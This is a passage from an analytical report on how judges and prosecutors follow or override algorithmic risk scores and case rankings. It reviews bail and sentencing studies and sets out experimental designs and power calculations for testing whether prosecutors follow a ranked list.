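But an official often has information that the model lacks. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for signs of this in 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates hold bail hearings for the more serious misdemeanours and decide whether to release a person on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or to set a secured bond, which does. The researchers fitted models to these decisions afterwards to see which ones no simple rule could explain, but did not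 test any advice.

For each magistrate, researchers generated the full set of small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best tree. They called a decision unexplainable if every tree in the set predicted it incorrectly. The share of unexplainable decisions ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates and was about 18% overall.

The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions and traced every one to a gap or error in the data. Some forms contained mistakes, such as one with boxes ticked for two kinds of bond that a person cannot receive at the same hearing. In other cases the magistrate knew about events outside the county, such as a defendant missing court because he was in custody elsewhere. The remaining decisions depended on details that the database did not record. For example, of two people facing the same class of charge for family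 assault, only one got a personal bond, because the other's assault was more severe.

This is good evidence that court databases leave out things magistrates care about. It is weaker evidence that those things caused the unusual decisions, because the researchers relied on the magistrates' written reasons, and most hearings produce some detail that could justify either outcome. Reading a sample of decisions that the trees predicted correctly would show whether such details were less common there.

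Officials may also draw the opposite conclusion from a fact that the model uses, because of something else they know. Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates sometimes released people who had felony charges pending, reasoning that the open case would ensure punishment for any new offence. A risk model will usually count a pending case against someone. In a bail checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, being charged with a new offence while another case was pending added 7 points out of a possible 24, more than any other factor.

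A prosecutor's office could ask lawyers to note why they depart from its list and sort the notes by the causes that Manchanda and colleagues found. If the notes often cited data errors, the office could improve data entry. If they often mentioned the same missing detail, such as video of the offence, the office could add it to the model. The office would still need to check whether the departures led to better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

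### Wanting something the model does not measure

An official can accept a prediction and still reject the decision it seems to support. Pruss's research summary of her paper *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how this happened with Virginia's sentencing tool. Young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool, but judges systematically departed from it. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to offend again and still think his youth makes him less to blame.

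Prosecutors could have the same disagreement with a list based on past dismissals. On the checklist described earlier, a man booked on a single domestic violence charge, with nothing else against him, gets the highest score. A prosecutor who thinks her office drops too many of these cases might agree that the office would normally dismiss this one and work harder on it for that reason, and a more accurate model would not change her mind.

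Officials also differ from one another. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases in Harris County and found that the same magistrate decided them the same way about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. For one pair of magistrates, models of their decisions predicted different outcomes in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Some of this could reflect facts missing from the data that made the cases less similar than they looked. But if magistrates do apply different policies, any single recommendation will conflict with what some of them want.

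### How a recommendation can make a mistake cheaper

A bail judge who releases someone takes a risk that a stricter judge avoids. If the person commits a crime, everyone can see that the release went badly, but nobody can tell whether a person kept in jail would have behaved. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if she had released him.

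The economist Alex Albright turns this difference into a simple model. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, supposes that a judge chooses between harsh bail, which requires money, and lenient bail, which doesn't. The judge's costs are purely reputational. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, costs her nothing after harsh bail, because the public will think she was right to be strict. The expected costs to the judge are therefore

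cost of harsh bail = P(detention) × cost of detention

cost of lenient bail = P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct

where P(detention) is the chance that a defendant given harsh bail stays in jail, and P(misconduct) is the chance of misconduct after lenient bail. The judge picks whichever costs her less, so she sets harsh bail when

cost of detention / cost of misconduct < P(misconduct) / P(detention)

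For example, suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail and a 15% chance of misconduct if she doesn't. She loses 1 unit of reputation if he stays in jail and 4 units if he commits misconduct after she decides against money bail. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with money bail and 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 without it, so she sets money bail.

Now suppose the state recommends lenient bail for people like him. If he misses court, she can say that she followed the recommendation, so her loss from misconduct falls from 4 to 3. Her expected loss from lenient bail is now 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so she lets him go without paying. The recommendation changed her decision by reducing the blame she would face, while her estimate of his chance of misconduct stayed at 15%.

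Albright gives examples of officials who seem to think this way. During New York's bail reforms, according to a news report she quotes, judges "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. Going against advice can make the blame worse. The district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

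### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Albright tested the model on Kentucky in 2011 because officials there already had the predictions before anyone told them what to do with them. Soon after an arrest, a court employee scored the defendant on a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The employee could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

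On 8 June 2011, a new state law began to recommend lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed had only to give a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk". The state did not change how it calculated the scores.

If recommendations only inform judges about risk, this law should have changed nothing, because the risk levels were already available. If they reduce the blame judges face, lenient bail should have become more common at low and moderate risk. Albright examined more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and found that, relative to high-risk cases, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%.

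That comparison covers all the cases that received a recommendation. To find the effect on marginal cases, Albright compared people who scored just under 14 with people who scored 14 or slightly more. The two groups had nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only those below 14 had a recommendation in their favour.

1. **After the law.** Crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of this gap came from the word "high" itself, and some from the fact that people just above the line more often had a previous felony conviction.
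2. **Before the law.** The same gap was 6.5 points. No recommendation existed yet, so this gap measures the effect of the label and the convictions.
3. **The difference.** Subtracting one from the other leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk level by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who heard the label responded to it equally in both periods, they must have used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).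 Correcting for the other 20% gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 points, which Albright reports as a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for marginal cases.

This range reflects only one source of uncertainty and leaves out ordinary sampling error. The records cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. However, a separate check supports the result. Judges should learn almost nothing from hearing "low risk" about people arrested for a misdemeanour who have no risk factors, yet the share of these people given lenient bail also rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

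The role of blame is less certain. Judges may instead have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, preferred to avoid having to give a reason, or anchored on the recommended choice. In a more recent abstract, Albright writes only that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would also cover some of these explanations. In December 2025, Albright listed the paper as still under revision for a journal.

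An earlier draft (Albright 2024) also found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. The 2025 version no longer reports this result, so it deserves less weight than the main finding.

The judges also kept much of their independence. The law recommended lenient bail in about 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32%. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4. Even after lenient bail became more common, judges required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the state had advised against it.

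Lenient bail doesn't necessarily reduce time in jail, since some people would have paid to get out anyway. According to a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### Would a list protect a prosecutor from blame?

A prosecutor deciding whether to release someone early faces a similar choice. If she releases the man in the bar fight on Friday and he attacks someone on Saturday, people will ask her why. They probably won't question her if he spends the weekend in jail while she waits for the police summary packet.

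In Albright's model, she would lose nothing by waiting, because her office does not bear the cost of those nights in jail. Releasing the man would carry some risk for her as long as he might do harm and she might be blamed. Even if a recommendation cut that blame by nine-tenths, waiting would still be better for her. Reducing blame can therefore change her decision only if she also has some reason to care about his time in jail.

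Real prosecutors presumably care about jailing people for no purpose, and a full jail may cause political trouble for the head of the office. But an office that wanted more early releases might do well to make the detention visible, for instance by sending each reviewing attorney a monthly count of the nights people spent in jail on cases she later dismissed. Waiting too long would then hurt her own record.

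A ranking also gives prosecutors less protection from blame than Kentucky's law gave judges. The legislature told judges what to do, while a ranking only sets the order in which prosecutors read files. If a release went wrong, an assistant prosecutor could hardly claim that she had been following the list's instructions. The head of the office could protect her more by recommending early release for everyone above a certain score, but that would shift some of the blame to the head, an elected official who might not want it.

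The list could even discourage lawyers from releasing people near the bottom. Before the office had a model, a lawyer could drop a weak case without attracting attention. Once the case is on record as 19th out of 20 for likely dismissal, she may expect to have to explain herself if she drops it and something goes wrong.

Albright also distinguishes between advice that shares out a fixed supply and advice that can change the total. Some American counties rank homeless people by need and offer the available housing in that order, so the ranking determines who gets a home but not how many homes there are. A prosecutor's list works the same way when lawyers have time for only five early reviews a day. But the number of people they release after reading the files isn't fixed, so blame could affect that number even if it doesn't affect the reviews.

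### Private and public scores in the Czech Republic

An experiment with Czech prosecutors could show whether they respond differently to a score when other people can see it. Ramos Maqueda (2025, *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*) registered the plan in January 2025 and described it as the first experiment, to his knowledge, on how risk scores affect prosecutors' decisions. He planned to invite all 1,250 active Czech prosecutors and 80 trainees through an official email from the Deputy Supreme Prosecutor.

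Each participant reads about two invented theft cases and recommends a sentence for each. The survey software randomly assigns participants to three equal groups. The first group gets no score for the defendant's risk of reoffending. The second gets a score and is told that only the prosecutor can see it. The third also gets a score but is told that it is in the court file, where the judge and others can read it. The main outcomes are whether the prosecutor recommends prison, how long a sentence she recommends, how likely she thinks the defendant is to reoffend, and whether she would mention his prospects of living an orderly life in her reasons.

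The two groups with scores receive the same information about the defendant, so any difference between them must come from knowing who else can see the score. If 40% of prosecutors recommended prison with no score, 50% with a high private score and 60% with a high public one, the first 10-point increase would measure how much the score changed the prosecutors' own judgment, whether through information or anchoring. The second would measure the effect of making the score public.

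Fear of blame could explain that second increase, but so could tactics. A prosecutor who expects a high score to make the judge harsher may ask for a longer sentence to match. Ramos Maqueda planned to ask participants what they thought the judge would do, which should help separate the two explanations. If prosecutors with public scores asked for more prison but did not expect the judge to be any harsher, fear of blame would be the more likely explanation.

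The experiment will probably be too small to detect small effects. Ramos Maqueda expected only 200 to 250 people to finish, or about 75 in each group. If about half of them recommend prison in a given case, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. Using two cases per person helps somewhat. The defendants are also invented and can't commit new crimes, so participants risk no real blame, and the experiment may understate how much prosecutors worry about blame at work.

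The registered survey concerns sentencing, when the prosecutor has already decided to go ahead with the case, and a score for reoffending, which is very different from a score for likely dismissal. The survey was due to run in January and February 2025, but no results are public, and the registry entry lists no papers or data.

### Tools that officials ignore

Officials can also ignore advice completely. In the early months of the pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates whether a person will be reconvicted within three years of leaving prison. The state had spent nearly a decade developing it, partly to reduce its prison population. Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials across the state and found that judges routinely ignored it, calling it "worthless", "a waste of time" and "a non-thing".

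Most of the judges wanted more data when they passed sentence, and even some who liked risk tools in general did not find this one useful, so distrust of algorithms was not the main reason they made little use of it. After years of protest at public hearings, the state's sentencing commission had removed the scores from what judges saw. When a defendant was rated low or high risk, the tool only encouraged the judge to order more information, usually a report on the defendant's background.

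In many counties, those reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. In others, they already included a different risk score. More than half the judges said they would have preferred more useful information, such as which treatments work best for people whose cases involve drugs.

Following the advice could also do harm. A report could take 60 days, so ordering one for a low-risk person with a short sentence might keep him in jail longer. One judge refused to make people wait "eight more weeks in jail because some computer program said so." Probation officers, who usually write the reports, were already overworked and dreaded getting many more requests. Worries about racial bias and dehumanisation were also common, but Pruss found that they were secondary reasons for not using the tool.

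Some judges didn't know where to find the tool's output or that they were supposed to use it. One was attending an online training session during the interview with Pruss. A judge who never saw the advice hasn't overridden it, but no one could tell from court records whether a judge had rejected the advice or never seen it, unless the court also recorded who had opened it.

Interviews with 23 people cannot show how common each reason was across Pennsylvania, and people don't always know why they ignore something. But according to Pruss, the commission's early analysis also found that the tool had no effect. A prosecutor's list could fail in similar ways. Under the early-review plan described above, a lawyer who releases someone has to read the case again when the summary packet arrives, so following the list means more work for her. A busy lawyer might stop opening the list without having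 any opinion about the model.

Angèle Christin did fieldwork on how prosecutors and judges used a pretrial risk tool. According to Pruss's summary, they resisted the tool because they felt threatened by technology that could be used to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. Pruss reports that police officers in Los Angeles reacted similarly to software that predicted where crime would happen.

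This fear could be stronger in a prosecutor's office, because superiors can supervise assistant prosecutors closely. The head of the office could promise not to use departures from the list in performance reviews. Lawyers might then be more willing to use their own judgment, but the office would find it harder to deal with anyone who released people without reading their files.

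## How to test whether the advice is followed

The rate of agreement, meaning the share of cases in which the decision matches the advice, doesn't show whether prosecutors follow the advice. If an office's lawyers released 78% of the people whose cases the model had flagged, they might have released just as many without the model. In the city that Lin and colleagues studied, prosecutors dismissed just under 80% of the cases with the top checklist score, but the checklist didn't exist when they made those decisions, so it can't have influenced them.

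Low agreement between prosecutors and the model can be just as misleading as high agreement. Suppose the model recommends releasing everyone in a group. If prosecutors would have released 20% of them without the model and release 50% with it, they reject the advice half the time, but it has changed at least 30% of their decisions.

To measure influence, an office needs to know what its lawyers would have decided without the advice. It can find out by calculating a score for every case and using a random draw to decide which scores the lawyers see. Then

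influence = share of decisions that match the advice when lawyers see it − share that match when the office computes it but hides it

A case's rank isn't an explicit recommendation, so the office has to define in advance what counts as following the advice, such as releasing a flagged person the same day.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in a bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court used the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. One clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number was coming, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The judge tended to be harsher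 at higher scores even when the scores were hidden. Someone who looked only at the cases with visible scores might have thought that showing the judge the scores caused this pattern.

### Two hundred flagged cases

In a hypothetical test, an office flags 200 cases over about six weeks, and its prosecutors review all of them soon after booking. A computer picks 100 at random and shows the model's score with the file. For the other 100, it stores the score without showing it. The prosecutors release 78 people early in the first group and 70 in the second, so showing the score raises the early-release rate by 78% − 70% = 8 percentage points.

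Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) = 0.062

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either side, from −4 to 20. The scores might have changed one decision in five, or none.

The head of the office might report that the test found no significant influence and that her lawyers therefore think for themselves. That would be a mistake, because a test with 100 cases in each group would detect a true influence of 8 points only about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The number of cases this requires in each group is roughly

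n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two release rates. With 78% and 70%, n is about 470. At the 35 early reviews a week that Lin and colleagues considered feasible, the office would need 27 weeks to collect 940 cases. If the true influence were 4 points, it would need about 1,970 cases in each group, which would take more than two years.

An average effect of 8 points can also hide changes in both directions. With the score, lawyers might release 12 people in 100 whom they would otherwise have kept in jail, but keep 4 whom they would otherwise have released, perhaps because they are tired of computer advice that repeats what they already know. Breaking the results down by lawyer might reveal this, though the groups would be small.

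Finding that visible scores lead to more releases does not show whether the extra releases were mistakes. One rough check is to count how many of the released people the office charges later, when the police summary packet arrives. Suppose the office releases 70 people when scores are hidden and later charges 7 of them, and releases 78 when scores are visible and later charges 12. The visible scores then brought eight more releases and five more reversals. That would be a bad sign, although the count could miss some mistakes because a lawyer may be reluctant to reverse her own decision.

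### Separating early reading from the visible score

Lawyers in the invented office read all 200 files early, so the comparison measures only how the score sways their judgment. A ranking also changes when they read a file. To separate the two effects, the office could assign flagged cases at random to four groups, crossing the time of reading with the visibility of the score. The outcome has to be the final charging decision, because nobody can be released early if the lawyer reads the file at the usual time. The results might look like this, with invented dismissal rates:

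| | Score hidden | Score visible |
|---|---|---|
| Read at the usual time | 70% | 72% |
| Read early | 73% | 81% |

When scores are hidden, reading cases early raises the dismissal rate by 3 percentage points. Timing alone has this effect, possibly because lawyers don't want to send the police to arrest the same person twice. Showing the score raises the rate by 2 points when lawyers read at the usual time, with the summary packet in the file, and by 8 points when they read early, with less evidence. The 6-point difference suggests that lawyers rely more on the score when they have less evidence.

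An office that introduced a list with visible scores would see its rate rise from 70% to 81%, but it could not tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of that 11-point rise came from the score. If it hid the scores, the rate would rise by only 3 points, and the office would keep the benefit of early reading.

This design needs a lot of cases. The estimate of the 6-point gap includes random error from all four groups, so measuring the gap as precisely as the average effect of showing the score would take about four times as many cases.

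Hiding the score is also hard, because a lawyer who receives a file a day sooner than usual can guess that it ranked high. To prevent this, the office would have to mix some randomly chosen unflagged files into the early pile. These files take up places on the list, but the places aren't wasted, since prosecutors in Lin and colleagues' city dismissed 47% of all the cases they reviewed.

Some American offices have run or planned trials at intake, the stage at which lawyers first review new cases. Giving Compass, a website for charitable donors, summarises a Justice Innovation Lab report on what the report calls the first randomised trial of intake in a local prosecutor's office in the United States. According to the summary, early screening improved efficiency, effectiveness and fairness. The trial tested prompt review of low-level cases, so it doesn't show whether a score influences prosecutors'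 decisions.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Cermeno Leon and Ferreira, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, whose staff are not prosecutors. The experiment tested two changes, separately and together. One assigned cases to analysts automatically instead of letting managers choose, and the other suggested completion dates. The suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly among analysts whose managers still chose their cases. Automatic assignment lowered productivity, apparently because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. If the agency had introduced both changes together everywhere, it could easily have concluded that the dates had no effect.

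### Cheaper tests

A small office may not be able to run four groups for a year, but it can learn something from how it already handles its list.

Breaking ties at random takes very little effort. The dismissal checklist gives whole-number scores no higher than 4, so many files will have the same score. If there is time to read two more files early on a Friday and six are tied on 3, a clerk can draw two at random. The office can then compare what happens to the drawn and undrawn files from that day. This measures the effect of early reading on cases at the score where time runs out. It doesn't measure how the score influences a lawyer, because all six files have the same score. If a lawyer looks through the six and takes the two easiest instead of the two drawn, early reading will look more effective than it is. The office can reduce this bias by still comparing the drawn files with the undrawn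 ones, regardless of which the lawyer read.

Comparing files just above and just below the list's cut-off can show whether the list matters without a random draw. In Zacatecas, the files ranked 300th and 301st should be almost identical, except that only the 300th is on the list. If files just above the cut-off finish sooner than those just below it, the list is the likely reason. This reasoning holds only if nobody can move a file across the cut-off and nothing else changes there. A police officer who knows how files are scored could move one across by adding a charge.

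Comparing cases just above and below a cut-off works badly with a short checklist, because cases one point apart can differ substantially. In Lin and colleagues' data, a single point went with a difference of around 7 percentage points in the dismissal rate, although no lawyer had seen a score. An office that compared cases at +1 with cases at 0 could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the advice. Albright dealt with a similar problem in Kentucky by subtracting the gap that existed at the same cut-off before the law changed. A prosecutor's office could do the same if it calculated scores for a few months before showing them to anyone.

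### When lawyers carry the rule to hidden cases

An office could also hide the scores on random days. This is easy to organise, but each lawyer works on both kinds of day. After a few weeks she will have learned that an arrest on one domestic violence charge, with nothing else on the record, scores 4, and she can use that score on days when it is hidden.

Suppose lawyers released 70% of flagged people before the office had a model. Three months after the launch, they release 78% on days with scores and 75% on days without. The test would show a 3-point effect, although the scores have raised the release rate by 8 points. The office could look for this problem by comparing the days without scores with the period before the launch, or by checking whether the gap between the two kinds of day shrinks over time. Neither check is conclusive, since other things may change over three months. Another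 drawback of randomizing by day is that the same lawyer may handle every file on a given day, in which case five files from one day carry less information than five from different days.

The Dane County trial had the same weakness. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, mostly about past convictions and missed court dates, and a judge who saw the scores in half the cases could have learned to predict them in the rest. Imai and colleagues did address a narrower problem, which is that a score the judge saw at one hearing could affect how the judge treated the same person at the next. They analysed only first arrests during the study, about 1,900 cases.

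Assigning whole offices to use the tool or go without it avoids most of this problem. Babiarz, Miller and Seiler (2026), in *AI-Integrated Tools for Improved Civil Prosecution Outcomes in Trafficking Cases*, registered a trial of this kind with Brazil's federal labour prosecutors. The tool, Bússola I.A., scores tips about labour trafficking so that prosecutors can pursue the most promising first. The trial gives it to 11 of 23 jurisdictions, which roughly match Brazilian states, with the other 12 as controls.

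This protection comes at a statistical price, because cases from the same jurisdiction tend to resemble one another. Researchers measure the resemblance with the intracluster correlation ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between jurisdictions. Having m cases in each jurisdiction inflates the variance of the result by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The researchers expect at least 700 cases, or about 30 in each jurisdiction. In earlier data on fines, ρ was 0.02. This makes the factor 1 + 29 × 0.02 = 1.58, so the 700 cases give about as much information as 440 independent ones. If ρ were 0.10, they would give only as much as about 180.

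The Brazilian trial of Bússola I.A. can't show whether prosecutors follow the scores, though it may show whether the tool as a whole is useful. The tool also summarises and maps tips, describes photographs and drafts legal documents. The main outcome is the total value of the civil penalties in each case, which could rise because of better drafting. The analysis covers only cases in which investigators found trafficking, and the tool helps prosecutors choose which tips to investigate, so the jurisdictions that have it may end up with a different mix of cases. Babiarz and her colleagues registered the plan in June 2026, three months after the listed end of the intervention, so the registration gives less protection than usual against choosing a method to suit the results.

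### Wrong scores on closed files

None of these tests can easily show whether prosecutors notice when the model is wrong, because nobody knows the right answer in advance in a live case. An office could find out by putting false scores on closed files. It shouldn't do this with live files, where a false score could keep someone in jail.

Suppose 20 lawyers at a training session each read the same ten closed files. One file contains clear video of the arrested man throwing the first punch. Ten of the lawyers see that file with a score of 4, and the other ten with a score of −1. If seven of the first ten would release him and two of the second ten would, the higher score has led about half of the first group to release him despite the video. To test for the opposite error, the office could put a low score on a file that rests on an illegal search and count how many lawyers fail to mention the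 search.

The same session can show effects of the advice that averages miss. Five strict lawyers might become more lenient and five lenient ones stricter, leaving the average unchanged. Ramos Maqueda's plan for the Czech sentencing experiment proposes measuring whether prosecutors who see a score decide the same case more alike than those who don't. The Czech software also balances the groups by gender and by whether participants are district prosecutors, since both are associated with differences in decisions there. An office with only 20 lawyers could balance its groups by experience.

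Lawyers know they are in training and may read more carefully than they would on a busy day, so the test would probably understate over-reliance. Those who suspect that some scores are false will also look for them, and may go on distrusting the real scores afterwards. At the end of the session, the office should explain what it did, and it would be hard to surprise the same lawyers again.

### Recording a first view

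The case-management software could prompt each lawyer to enter a provisional decision before it displays the score. The office could then count how often lawyers change their minds, without permanently hiding any scores. If the lawyer in the bar-fight case enters "keep in jail", sees 0.78 and releases the man, the log records a change.

People also change their minds when they reconsider a decision without new information. To separate this from the effect of the score, the office would have to ask a random group of prosecutors to reconsider without seeing one. If prosecutors reverse 12% of their decisions after seeing a score and 5% after reconsidering without one, the score accounts for about 7 percentage points.

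The method assumes that a lawyer's first view is the one she would have formed in an office with no model. This becomes less true as she gains experience with the scores, as it did for the people in Noti and Chen's experiment. The number of times lawyers change their minds could therefore fall over the years while the model's influence grows.

Writing down a view before seeing the score can make a prosecutor defend that view, which reduces the score's influence. This may be desirable, but if the office later dropped the step to save time, the test result would no longer apply.

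### The trial in Zacatecas

In their trial in Zacatecas, Sobrino and colleagues mark a random half of each week's top 600 files for priority. They plan to do this for six weeks, which gives about 1,800 files in each group, and to follow every file for six months. They do not tell prosecutors which unmarked files belong to the comparison group, so nobody can deliberately neglect those files. A file can enter the trial only once, so if it is still open the next week, the next-highest eligible file takes its place.

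With 1,800 files in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points in the share that finish, which is good for research on prosecutors. But because of the rule against repeats, the trial will have used 3,000 of the highest-ranked files by the sixth week, so it will have to go further down the ranking than a normal weekly list would. The result will be an average over files that are less ready to close than those an office would usually list.

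Sobrino and colleagues accurately describe the trial as a test of "prioritized visibility itself". A mark draws a lawyer's attention to a file and also signals that the model predicts it will finish soon. The trial can't separate those effects. It also can't show whether the ranking is good at choosing files, because both groups come from the top of it. The researchers could test this by putting the same mark on a third group drawn at random from the whole backlog. If marking sped up those files just as much, the office could get the same benefit by marking files at random.

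A more serious problem with comparing marked and unmarked files is that lawyers' time is limited, so extra time spent on marked files leaves less for the others. Suppose 180 of the 300 files in each group would finish within six months without any marks. With the marks, 195 marked files finish but only 165 unmarked ones. The trial shows a gain of 30 files, or 10 percentage points, but the office finishes the same total of 360. If 175 unmarked files finish instead, the trial shows a gain of 20 files, but the office finishes only 10 more than it would have without the marks.

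Lawyers might also take the time from files outside the top 600. The unmarked group would then do as well as before, but files that the trial doesn't follow would do worse. For example, an old assault case that needs three interviews could wait longer because a lawyer spent the week closing thefts.

To test whether lawyers take time from unmarked files to work on marked ones, the office could mark 100 files in some weeks and 500 in others, choosing the weeks at random. If unmarked files did worse after the weeks with more marks, lawyers would be taking time from them. Six weeks would be too few, and the effects of one week's marks would carry over into the next. Randomising whole units or offices, as in Brazil, would be more reliable as long as the researchers counted everything each one finished, including files that were never listed. Zacatecas has only one intake unit in the trial, so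 the researchers would need other offices to join.

The trial's current stage is not entirely clear, because most of the 2026 paper refers to it in the future tense but one passage calls it "ongoing". The latest account is a news article from August, Infobae's *Cómo es el modelo de IA que el Tec de Monterrey desarrolló* (2026). It reports that the team is evaluating a tool for thefts and less serious crimes, which selects 600 files a week and sends 300 to prosecutors. It also reports that after almost six months, about 10% more of the prioritised files were moving forward, and they were doing so a month earlier on average.

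This is encouraging and rare evidence from working prosecutors, but the article omits details needed to judge it. It doesn't say whether "10% more" is a relative increase or percentage points, so if 60% of the comparison files moved forward, it could mean 66% or 70%. It also doesn't say how many files the figures cover. The margin of error for a gap between 60% and 66% would be about 8 points with one week's files and about 3 points with all six weeks'. "Moving forward" may also include steps well short of closing a case. Some of the month's difference could also have arisen because the trial slowed the unmarked files.

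The same team built another list, for which a random draw is harder to defend. According to Infobae, each week's list consists of the 25 women most likely to return to the office's gender unit within two years, in some cases because the violence has continued. In a test on old records, about 15 of the 25 did return, against about 4 under the usual procedure. Withholding attention from half of the women at the top of that list could lead to deaths. An office could instead keep the 15 highest-ranked women on the list and draw the other ten at random from the next 20, whose scores probably differ little. It would learn less about the women at greatest risk, but none of those 15 would lose her place.

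American prosecutors have also agreed to tests that involve random assignment or hidden information. According to the Deason Center's *Dallas County Screening and Charging Time*, researchers and the Dallas district attorney's office designed a randomised trial of early contact with victims, after one researcher had spent over 70 hours watching staff handle new cases. Stanford's *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* describes a planned trial, in up to a dozen offices, of hiding details about race from charging lawyers. An office willing to hide those details could presumably also hide a model's score from its lawyers.

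### What the office has to record

All of these tests depend on records that most case-management systems were never built to keep. For the man arrested after the bar fight, a complete entry might look like this:

| Record | Example | Why the office needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.78 | To measure agreement, for hidden scores as well as visible ones |
| Rank | 4th of 20 | To see whether a high place has an effect beyond the score |
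| Time opened | Friday, 10:40 | To see whether and when a lawyer read the file |
| First view | Keep in jail; 40% chance of dismissal | To see how far the lawyer moved |
| Time shown | Friday, 11:15 | To confirm that she saw the score, and that her first view came before it |
| Decision | Release, 11:40 | To calculate influence |
| Reason | No statement from the injured man | To find out what the model lacks |

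The office needs these records for every case, including those that the model didn't flag. If it keeps them only for flagged cases, it can't find weak cases that were ranked near the bottom and that nobody opened. It should also store the result of any random draw and the version of the model that produced the score. Without the version, the office could mistake the effect of a change in the model's weights during the test for a change in how prosecutors make decisions.

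The time shown matters because lawyers may not look at a score that is displayed. Suppose the software in the invented office hides each score behind a button, and lawyers press it in only half of the cases. The overall influence of 8 points comes entirely from that half, so the influence where lawyers looked is 8/0.5 = 16 points. The office should not simply compare cases in which lawyers pressed the button with those in which they didn't, because lawyers may look mainly when they are unsure.

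Some entries in the log will be less reliable than they appear. A file can be open on a screen when the lawyer isn't reading it. Busy lawyers may type "insufficient evidence" as the reason for every release. A lawyer who thinks her supervisor will use the log to judge her may enter a cautious first view, or one she guesses will match the score. The head of the office could reduce that worry by letting outside researchers hold the individual records and report only totals, but she would then have to read a sample of the files herself to look for careless releases.

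## What happened when officials saw the advice and kept the decision

The best field evidence on scores that officials can see comes from judges who set bail or passed sentence. None of the studies below tested a ranked list, and only the one from Virginia may partly reflect what prosecutors did. The studies can show how much a score changes an official's decision in a case, and whether officials make better decisions when they depart from the score, but not how a list affects which files they open.

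The effect sizes apply to prosecutors less well than the methods do. A bail judge tries to predict what a person will do after release, and a risk score is designed to predict the same thing. A prosecutor weighs evidence, whereas a dismissal score is based on her colleagues' past decisions.

### Six points of influence in Dane County

In the Wisconsin bail trial described earlier, the court showed the judge the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases. The tool gives two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or 6 or the flag was on, and otherwise a signature bond, a promise to return to court with no money up front.

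Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same main results. Their counts show how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation:

| Recommendation | Agreement, score hidden | Agreement, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
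| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

When the judge saw the score, the judge agreed with it about three times in four. But the judge also agreed with it 69.9% of the time without seeing it, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 9.5). In the trial's table, 70% is the agreement rate for hidden recommendations, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report it as the rate at which judges followed visible ones.

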